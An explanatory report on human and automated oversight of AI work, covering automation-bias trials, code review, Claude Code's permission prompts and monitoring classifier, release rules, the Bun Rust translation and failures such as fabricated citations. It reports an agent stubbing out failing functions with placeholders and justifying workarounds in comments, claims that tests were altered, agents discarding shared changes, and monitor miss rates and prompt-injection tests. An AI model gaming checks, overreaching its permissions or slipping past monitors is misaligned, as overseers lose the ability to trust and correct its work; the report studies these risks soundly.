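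These figures don't describe a normal clinic, because a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would not stay in use for long. In the MASAI screening trial, radiologists who used a real AI system found more cancers than those who didn't. But Dratsch and colleagues' study shows that expertise only partly protects a reviewer against a wrong suggestion.

Training in AI use doesn't fully protect reviewers either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. One randomly chosen group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70% of the physicians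 consulted ChatGPT, and those in the group with faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians in the trial scored 84.9% with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with faulty advice. It wrongly presents the gap as the effect of using AI. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measured the harm from wrong advice. The effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger than 14 points, since some never consulted it. All the participants had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

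In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

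In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had answered 48 of those correctly by themselves, but their final answer was correct in only 31, a detection rate of about a third. Many of the missed errors were therefore on questions that the physicians couldn't answer anyway, and paying closer attention wouldn't have helped with those unless they had looked something up.

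In 48 cases, a physician started out right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These groups are small, and physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its citations more favourably. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that it can safely review an agent's work quickly because the agent cites its sources.

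### Why attention falls as the AI improves

Reviewers can also have a sensible reason to check a better system less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can either accept an AI's recommendation or work to find the right answer. She weighs her effort against the result, much as the worker does in Huang and colleagues' model.

For example, suppose a careful look is worth the effort to her only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, looking raises her chance by 25 points, so she looks every time and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85% of the time, looking raises it by only 15 points, so she accepts every recommendation and gets 15% of cases wrong. Her decisions are therefore worse with the better AI. In Dell'Acqua's full model, her doubt also varies from case to case. He assumes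 that a careful look always finds the right answer to keep the mathematics simple, but he argues that the same tension would remain if looking only made her more accurate.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications to pick out the applicants with good mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international skills test. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with feedback on the first 12 applications.

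Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent longer on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the recommendations less often than those with the 85%-accurate AI. Their assessments were also more accurate on average, but the difference was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua took the recruiters' stated confidence into account, and not when he just counted right and wrong decisions. The difference came almost entirely from experienced recruiters, who had more to add to a mediocre recommendation.

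The study has become better known in an exaggerated form. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which claims that recruiters with the high-quality AI did worse than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because in Dell'Acqua's results recruiters with either AI did better on average than those without.

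Rare errors also give reviewers little practice. If an agent gets 10% of entries wrong, a bookkeeper who checks 50 a day will find about five errors daily. At an error rate of 0.1%, she will find about one a month, and the rest of the time her checking will seem pointless. A more accurate agent can still leave fewer errors after review, even if reviewers catch a much smaller share of them. A 10% error rate with 80% detection leaves 2% of entries wrong, while a 1% error rate with only 14% detection leaves 0.86%. But a firm that upgrades its agent may wrongly count on the old detection rate and stop looking for the errors that remain.

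### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

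Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was right about whether hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time and people were right 55% of the time, but people with the AI's advice reached only 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, compared with 81% for people alone and 90% for people with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places.

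The type of task also mattered. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). The combination did better than either alone when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, and that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

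These averages are weaker evidence against human review than they look. A firm often doesn't know in advance whether its bookkeeper or its agent is better, so it can't just choose the better one. Most of the experiments also counted all errors equally. A reviewer who wrongly overrules ten small entries but stops one large false payment lowers the accuracy rate, yet may save the firm a lot of money. And in most of the experiments, people made decisions with the AI's advice rather than inspecting finished work.

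The experiments also predate most research on today's language models, but later medical trials fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen physicians access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% for those with access and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

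*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI did improve physicians' work. One, by Everett and colleagues (2026), found gains whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly do better than AI alone in either trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the benefits may be larger when physicians have had AI training or follow a structured way of working with AI.

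On the dermatology questions, too, CORA alone was right more often than physicians who had seen its answers (87.5% of the 736 decisions against 82.6%, according to the published counts). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. They corrected an earlier mistake in 9.1% of them and confirmed a correct diagnosis in another 82.2%, so about 91% were right. The AI's own prediction was wrong in 2.3%.

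Most of these tests make the AI look better than it would in practice, because someone had already collected the facts of each case and written them up or prepared the slides. In a real clinic or accounts department, the reviewer may know something that isn't in the file. But a firm can no longer assume that having a person sign off makes results more accurate on average.

### Code review when output doubles

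Experiments usually give a reviewer a few dozen items. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review at a software company whose output rose steeply. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

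The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the number per active developer was 2.09 times its earlier level.

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
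| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers can read carefully and still approve without comment, but this pattern is what one would expect if they had run out of time.

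Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed roughly flat, falling slightly. The merge rate also changed little, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%.

A flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If thinner review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would have had to undo them. But a revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. The rate therefore misses undiscovered security holes and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Since the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests, a flat rate also means roughly three times as many reverts.

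After adjusting for differences between developers, He and colleagues found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code, which is mildly reassuring.

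The revert rate is even weaker evidence of whether the lost human reviews mattered. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. Or faults may be building up unnoticed. To distinguish these explanations, the company could have experts re-examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that no person had reviewed.

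### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

People who review AI agents' work often have to approve actions as well as finished work, as Claude Code users originally did by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic describes a problem it calls approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop reading what they approve.

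Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is better evidence that reviewers miss errors than a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless and users should approve them.

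In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, a second AI system checks the agent's riskier actions. This second system blocks those it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest go ahead without asking the user. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, though large companies still had to switch it on.

The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, regardless of session length. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

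The testers were working on an unfamiliar project in a test environment, where a mistake could not hurt them. A developer whose own company's database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product, and its users save time if they trust the check. Its data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

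The check's miss rate depends on the test. In its first account, Anthropic reported that the check let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested it with artificial attacks, and its miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

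In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. This error is hard to remove because people give agents vague instructions. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that it may be worse than prompts for someone who reads each one closely.

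Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation before he relies on that result. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that a missed attack can do little damage.

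### What makes review work

The best-supported improvement is to give the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A bookkeeper who compares the agent's entry with the bank statement can find an error that the agent's own explanation would hide. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The support is mostly indirect, however. In experiments, the AI's explanations and citations often failed to protect people from its errors, but the experiments described here did not compare reviewers with and without independent records.

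A firm can measure its detection rate by planting known errors, as the researchers did with the physicians and the testers. If a bookkeeper finds 40 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%, provided that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Swapped digits are easy to plant and find, so using them could overstate her ability to spot a misunderstood contract. None of these studies tested whether planting errors also makes reviewers more attentive. The firm needs to keep a list of the planted errors so that it can remove any she misses.

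Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that a named person must be able to stop a decision without being penalised, because otherwise nobody will. This is plausible, especially if a refusal delays a manager's project, but it is a practitioner's opinion and he offers no experimental evidence.

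Reviewers may do better when they have more time for each item. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did better where they spent longer, and review comments became rarer at the company He and colleagues studied as the load on reviewers doubled. But neither study assigned review time at random, so other differences could explain the results. Giving reviewers fewer decisions may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that gap must reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan.

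Reviewing only a sample would leave more time for each item, but none of these studies compared it with reviewing everything, and it can find fewer errors. Suppose that 40 of 400 ledger entries are wrong. A hurried review of all 400 that catches 14% of errors finds five or six. A random sample of 40 entries contains about four errors, and a careful check that catches 80% of them finds about three. The random sample gives the firm a much better estimate of the agent's error rate, but it leaves more errors in the ledger. If the bookkeeper could instead pick 40 entries that contain half of the errors, she would find 16 at the same detection rate. To do that, she needs a way to tell which entries are likely to be wrong before she opens them.

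## Can an organisation let through only the outputs and actions it can trust?

A firm can have a second AI system score each of the agent's answers, then release the high-scoring ones and send the rest to the bookkeeper. Choosing the cut-off score is hard because the scoring system also makes errors, and answers that score 0.95 may not be right 95% of the time. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a way to find a cut-off that keeps errors among the released answers below a limit the firm chooses.

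### Choosing a release rule

The workflow uses two AI systems. A generator answers a question, for example about a company's accounts, and a verifier comments on the answer and scores it from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the firm uses the answer without human review. Otherwise the generator revises it and the verifier scores it again, up to a set number of rounds. If no answer reaches the threshold by then, a person does the task. A release rule combines a threshold with a round limit, such as 0.95 within four rounds, so three thresholds and ten limits make 30 candidate rules.

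To choose between the rules, the firm runs a pilot. For each task, it picks one of the thresholds at random and runs the workflow until an answer reaches that threshold or the rounds run out. An expert grades each passing answer as right or wrong, by the standard she applies to her own work. The firm also counts the tasks with no passing answer to estimate each rule's release rate, the share of AI outputs that the rule lets through without human review. One grade can count for several rules. If an answer first reached 0.95 in round three, every rule with that threshold and a limit of three or more rounds would have released it.

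The firm then tests each rule against the error rate it is willing to tolerate. If experts graded R of the answers a rule would release and found B errors, the firm calculates

P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B),

where α is the tolerated error rate and Bin(R, α) is the number of errors in R independent answers that each have a chance α of being wrong. This is the probability of seeing so few errors if the rule only just reached the limit. If it is small enough, the firm approves the rule. It then uses the approved rule with the highest estimated release rate, or has people do every task if no rule passes.

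Raising the threshold to make errors rare also makes the generator revise answers that a lower threshold would have released, and the revised answers can be worse. Cho and Sun prove this with an artificial example of three tasks. In each task, the generator's first and third answers are right and its second is wrong. The table shows the verifier's scores.

| | First answer (right) | Second answer (wrong) | Third answer (right) |
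|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Task B | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Task C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the firm releases the first answer to task A, the second to task B and the third to task C, so one in three is wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the first answer to task A no longer passes and the firm releases the wrong second answer instead, so two in three are wrong. With a threshold of 0.75, it releases only third answers, which are all correct. The release rate is 100% each time, so the firm can see the difference only from the gradings.

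More rounds can also raise or lower the error rate. On difficult financial questions, adding a second round raised it from 13.5% to 14.4% when the threshold was 0.90. When the verifier had to give a perfect score, going from one round to ten lowered the error rate from 6.3% (2 wrong answers in 32) to 1.5% (4 in 270).

### How many answers experts have to grade

Suppose the firm has fixed a single rule in advance and experts find no errors in the n answers they grade. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. So 59 graded answers with no errors support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of released answers are wrong. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1% takes 299 answers, because 0.99ⁿ falls much more slowly. Lijo's rule of 3/r, where r is the error rate to be ruled out, gives nearly the same numbers,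 60 and 300.

If the experts find one error, the firm needs 93 gradings instead of 59 to support the 5% claim. This will happen often even with a good rule, since a rule with a true error rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one error in 59 answers. The firm should decide on the number of gradings beforehand, because adding a few more until the result looks good enough makes a bad rule more likely to pass by luck.

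Testing several rules creates the same problem. If 30 rules each had a 5% error rate and an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 79%. The real rules are not independent because they share gradings, but the risk can still be well above 5%. Cho and Sun therefore divide the permitted risk among the rules and give larger shares to those that allow all ten rounds. At 95% confidence, the first of these to pass needs 102 error-free gradings instead of 59, and all 102 must be of answers that this rule would release.

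The number of gradings needed also rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the tolerated one. In a simulation with a 10% tolerance, the researchers counted how many gradings the firm needed for a 90% chance of choosing a rule that released at least 90% of tasks. It needed 600 if that rule's true error rate was 5%, but 16,300 if it was 9%. Halving the gap between the true and tolerated rates roughly quadruples the number of gradings needed, and the researchers prove that no other method of grading and releasing can avoid this.

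### A test on financial questions

Cho and Sun tried their method on 8,495 questions about company reports, such as how fast a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales peaked. The generator was a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the verifier was a stronger one, GPT-6 Luna. The generator got 53.6% of answers right in the first round and 88.7% by the tenth, so releasing every answer after ten rounds would have broken the researchers' 5% limit.

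They set aside 1,000 questions to test the chosen rules and repeated the pilot 30 times for each number of gradings, at 90% confidence. They also tried simpler rules that use no gradings and release an answer once the verifier has given high scores several rounds in a row.

| Way of choosing what to release | Release rate | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method, 1,000 gradings | 2.50% | 1.20% |
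| Cho and Sun's method, 3,000 gradings | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method, 5,000 gradings | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.30% | 0% |

The average release rate rises gradually with the number of gradings, but a single firm's rate would jump. With 1,000 gradings, 27 of the 30 pilots approved nothing, and the other three approved a rule that released any answer with a perfect score within ten rounds. With 5,000 gradings, 29 pilots chose that rule, which releases answers to 25% of the questions. The error rate hardly changes from row to row because nearly every successful pilot chose the same rule.

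The pilots needed so many gradings partly because few of the gradings concerned this rule. The two lower thresholds let through most answers, so only about one grading in eight was of an answer with a perfect score. A pilot with 1,000 gradings had roughly 120 of these, and a single error among them usually prevented approval.

The 1.20% figure is uncertain because it comes from only three wrong answers among the 250 that the rule released from the test set. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.5%. The rule with five scores in a row got 44 of 769 answers wrong, though its true error rate could be slightly below 5%. A firm using that rule could not have checked its error rate without graded answers.

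A fixed tolerance can also make the firm choose the wrong rule for releasing the AI's work. In the invented example from the accounts department, the bookkeeper charges €100 per task and gets 3% wrong, while the AI costs €2 per task. If the firm releases 25% of the AI's work, with errors in 1.2% of it, and has the bookkeeper do the rest, the average task costs €77 + 0.0255L, where L is the loss per error. If it releases 76.9%, with errors in 5.72%, the average is about €25 + 0.051L. The second rule breaks the 5% limit but is cheaper if an error costs less than about €2,000. The firm should therefore set its tolerance before testing, based on what errors cost.

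On 1,676 harder questions, no pilot approved any rule at the 5% limit, even with 800 gradings. Yet the rule that required a perfect score within ten rounds had an error rate of only 1.5% on the questions available for the pilots. At a 10% limit, 22 of 30 pilots with 800 gradings approved that rule. A firm that releases little may therefore have either a poor AI system or a good one with too little evidence to show it, and more grading helps only in the second case.

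Grading is also the main expense. Producing all the AI answers and scores, including some small preliminary tests, cost $317. If grading an answer took as long as answering the question by hand, the firm would recover the time spent grading 5,000 answers only after another 20,000 questions, by which point the rule would have released 5,000 answers. It would do so sooner if grading was quicker, or if it ran the pilot on real questions that staff had to answer anyway.

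### What the guarantee leaves open

No live experts took part in the study. Cho and Sun graded the answers against the question set's official solutions, which they corrected with the help of an AI coding tool. They left out 377 questions that had no reliable answer. An accounts department can't leave out its ambiguous invoices, and two experts may judge the same invoice differently.

The guarantee holds only while both AI systems and the mix of tasks stay as they were in the pilot. If the vendor replaces the model, or the firm takes over a subsidiary with foreign suppliers, the pilot's grades are no longer evidence of how accurate the new work is. Fraud is a harder problem, because a fraudster who learns what gets past the verifier will send more of it. A firm can watch for such changes by continuing to grade a random sample of released answers. Grading sixty a month would reveal a rise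 in the error rate from 1% to 10%, but not from 1% to 2%.

The limit on errors is also an average over all released answers, and it counts every error equally. A rule could meet a 5% limit even if all the errors it released were on payments above €50,000. The firm could test large payments separately, but it would then need to grade another 59 of them without finding an error, and it may not make that many in a year.

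Even when the guarantee holds, a release rate of 25% probably saves less than a quarter of staff time, because the verifier is most likely to give high scores to easy questions, which leaves the harder ones to staff.

### When tests do the checking

People need to grade far less of an AI system's work if a program can decide whether the work is right. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that developers use to run and test JavaScript programs, and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. The translation took 11 days, and the computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers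 would have needed a year.

Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Typically one copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner read much of the code himself, but he could hardly have studied all of the million new lines in that time. When he saw the same fault recurring, he changed the workflow's instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

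The team relied mainly on Bun's existing tests to check the new code. These are written in TypeScript, a third language, so the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions. The Linux suite has 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks, and the macOS and Windows suites have slightly fewer. Sumner accepted the new code once it passed all the tests on every platform, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

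Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both accounts could be true, since tests can be changed without being deleted. A change could also be justified. For example, one test required Bun to reject a deeply nested file, and it failed at first because the Rust version could read the file.

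By early July the team knew of 19 faults that the old version didn't have, and it had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so that version didn't add the file, although the developers' version did. In another case, an agent had left a temporary value in the code that reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that number, but evidently none of the tests did.

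The count of 19 predates the first stable release, so it is a minimum. Claude Code had been using the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change and that the new version fixed 128 old bugs. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced the stable release in *Bun 1.4* on 20 August, with 1,517 additional tests from Node.js, the older tool Bun is designed to replace. On 10 October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues. That total covers the whole program, so it is not a count of translation errors.

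The stable release came 14 weeks after the 11-day translation, though the team also added many features in between. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen, who had moved all his own development to Bun, complains about repeatedly missed release dates and more than 5,000 proposed code changes that were still open. His figures suggest that writing code had become much faster than the rest of the work, though they don't show that the translation was faulty.

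Few office tasks come with anything like Bun's 60,000 tests, which existed because its developers had been writing them for years and the old version showed what the new one should do. The closest equivalent in an accounts department is moving the ledger to new software, where every balance must match the old one, whereas a sales forecast has nothing comparable to match.

### Limits on what an agent can do

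Tests and release rules apply to finished work, but an agent can do damage while it is still working. Sumner's agents began to interfere with one another about two minutes after he set them to work on all 1,448 files. One ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in a shared folder, and another ran one that discards them. Sumner told the agents never to use such commands. Later, some of Bun's tests used so much memory and processor time that he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit both. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

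Withholding a permission is more reliable than telling an agent not to misuse it, because the agent may not follow the instruction. But enforced limits cover only the dangers that someone thought of, as the full disk showed.

The most useful limits concern actions that nobody can undo. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of the task, but a firm can often change it by holding payments overnight, keeping deleted files for 30 days, or having the agent save emails as drafts. Suppose a wrong payment costs €5,000 once the money has left but only €50 if someone stops it first. Delay alone would not reduce the loss, but if an automatic comparison with the orders catches 60% of wrong payments overnight, the average loss per error falls from €5,000 to €2,030.

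Separate test and live systems work in a similar way. The agent changes a copy of the ledger, a program compares the totals, and the firm updates the real ledger only if they agree. The Bun team released its new version first to volunteers and only later as a stable version. Releasing in this order limits how many people an error affects. However, the missing list entry in Bun shows that a test system can hide an error if it differs from the live one.

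A spending cap has to apply to the total as well as to each payment. An agent that may pay up to €500 at a time can lose €200,000 in 400 payments, but a daily limit of €2,000 stops it from losing more than that in a day. The cap works even if the firm doesn't know the agent's error rate, or if every copy of the agent makes the same mistake at once. It doesn't limit losses outside the payment system, such as those from a leaked customer list.

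A firm can widen these permissions in stages. Sumner had the agents translate three files before he gave them the other 1,445. Google did something similar with Duplex, its AI system for booking tables and appointments by phone. Shivam writes in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that experienced operators supervised each new kind of call in real time until the quality was good enough.

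In the accounts department, the agent could start with payments below €100 to known suppliers, and the bookkeeper would approve each one. After 299 payments without an error, the firm could let it make such payments without her approval, which would move them from the third to the fourth of Gartner's levels. The 299 payments are no evidence about large or foreign ones, so the bookkeeper would have to approve those until the agent had built up a separate record.

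### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can do some of the filtering itself by stopping to ask when it is unsure. Suppose it would get 40 of 400 invoices wrong and asks the bookkeeper about 60. If those 60 include 32 of the 40 it would get wrong, the other 340 contain eight errors, an error rate of 2.4% instead of 10%.

The results depend on whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. A firm might tell the agent to ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If the agent is well calibrated, no more than 5% of the invoices it handles without asking should be wrong. But if it reports 97% confidence on invoices it gets right only 85% of the time, it will handle them without asking and get 15% wrong.

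The firm can correct this kind of overconfidence by grading some of the work and raising the cut-off, perhaps to 99%. Cho and Sun set their cut-off this way, so their verifier's scores don't need to be accurate probabilities. But no cut-off helps if the agent is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that this weakness was mostly getting worse on open-ended research questions.

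An agent also has to recognise when it needs to ask. When Sumner told Claude to get all the parts of Bun to compile into a working program, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. A careful engineer would have reported that she couldn't translate them yet. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. When Sumner noticed them, he told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any code that needed such a comment.

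An alternative is to have another system decide when the agent must ask for approval. Meta does this with Muse, a personal agent it launched in September 2026 that can send emails, shop and book travel. Katie Paul of Reuters reports that a separate agent monitors the actions Muse plans and sometimes makes it ask for authorisation first. This avoids relying on Muse to flag its own uncertainty, but the monitoring agent also needs a good cut-off for when to interrupt. If it interrupts too often, users may approve requests without reading them, as many of Claude Code's testers did.

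### Handing over to a person

When an agent stops, someone has to take over. Meta's AI agent, Muse, can phone American businesses, for example to book a haircut or compare prices, but some of them hang up when they hear AI. *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on internal posts, describes how Meta tried to solve this by letting Muse pass requests from half of the company's employees to human contractors, who made the calls.

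A Meta vice-president wrote that human contractors making calls could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. She said only that the AI's own rate was lower, so we cannot tell how much the contractors added. They also solved an unusual problem, since a more accurate AI would not help if the other party refuses to talk to it.

The contractors also created risks. Employees warned that private information could reach the call centres, and one said a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating his internet bill. The vice-president admitted Meta should have told people about the human callers before the test, and Meta paused the feature. A spokesperson said that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosure.

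Hidden handovers make an AI system look more reliable than it is. Shivam reports that in 2019 about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and people had to step in on 15% of the others. The AI therefore handled at most about 64% of the calls alone, but customers who got a table would not have known whether a person had helped to book it. The AI company Perplexity acknowledged that people gave its shopping agent "occasional support" but didn't disclose how often. An organisation that buys an agent should ask the vendor how often people step in, because it may be relying on people it doesn't employ and sharing its data with them.

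If the organisation uses its own staff, it has to plan for many handovers at once. A bookkeeper can deal with 20 escalated invoices a day, but a supplier's new invoice format might make the agent stop on 300 of 400 in one morning. If those invoices can't wait, her manager will be tempted to lower the threshold for letting invoices through when the agent's work most needs checking.

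## What has gone wrong when AI systems worked unchecked, and who was held responsible?

Easy and familiar precautions, such as looking up a footnote or withholding the password to the live database, would have prevented most of the well-documented failures of unchecked AI work. In some of these cases, the AI system made a mistake in its assigned task. In others it overreached, meaning that it did something outside the task, such as deleting a company's data. Overreach needs different precautions, because checking the finished work happens too late to prevent it.

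### Mistakes at the assigned task

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. According to emails and letters the department released, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. Fortune (2025) reported that it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

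The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to format citations and summarise a court case, and acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department demanded the final instalment back, and CFO Dive confirmed that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte also had to correct the report, though it maintained that the findings were unaffected.

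Looking up each reference in a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books, but catching another error would have required reading the source. The report cited a real article, under a wrong title, to support a point about software design. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark lawsuit in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. His explanation to the judge contained another false citation, and so did a later filing. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

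The sanctions vary widely:

- In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure in Canada.
- In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.
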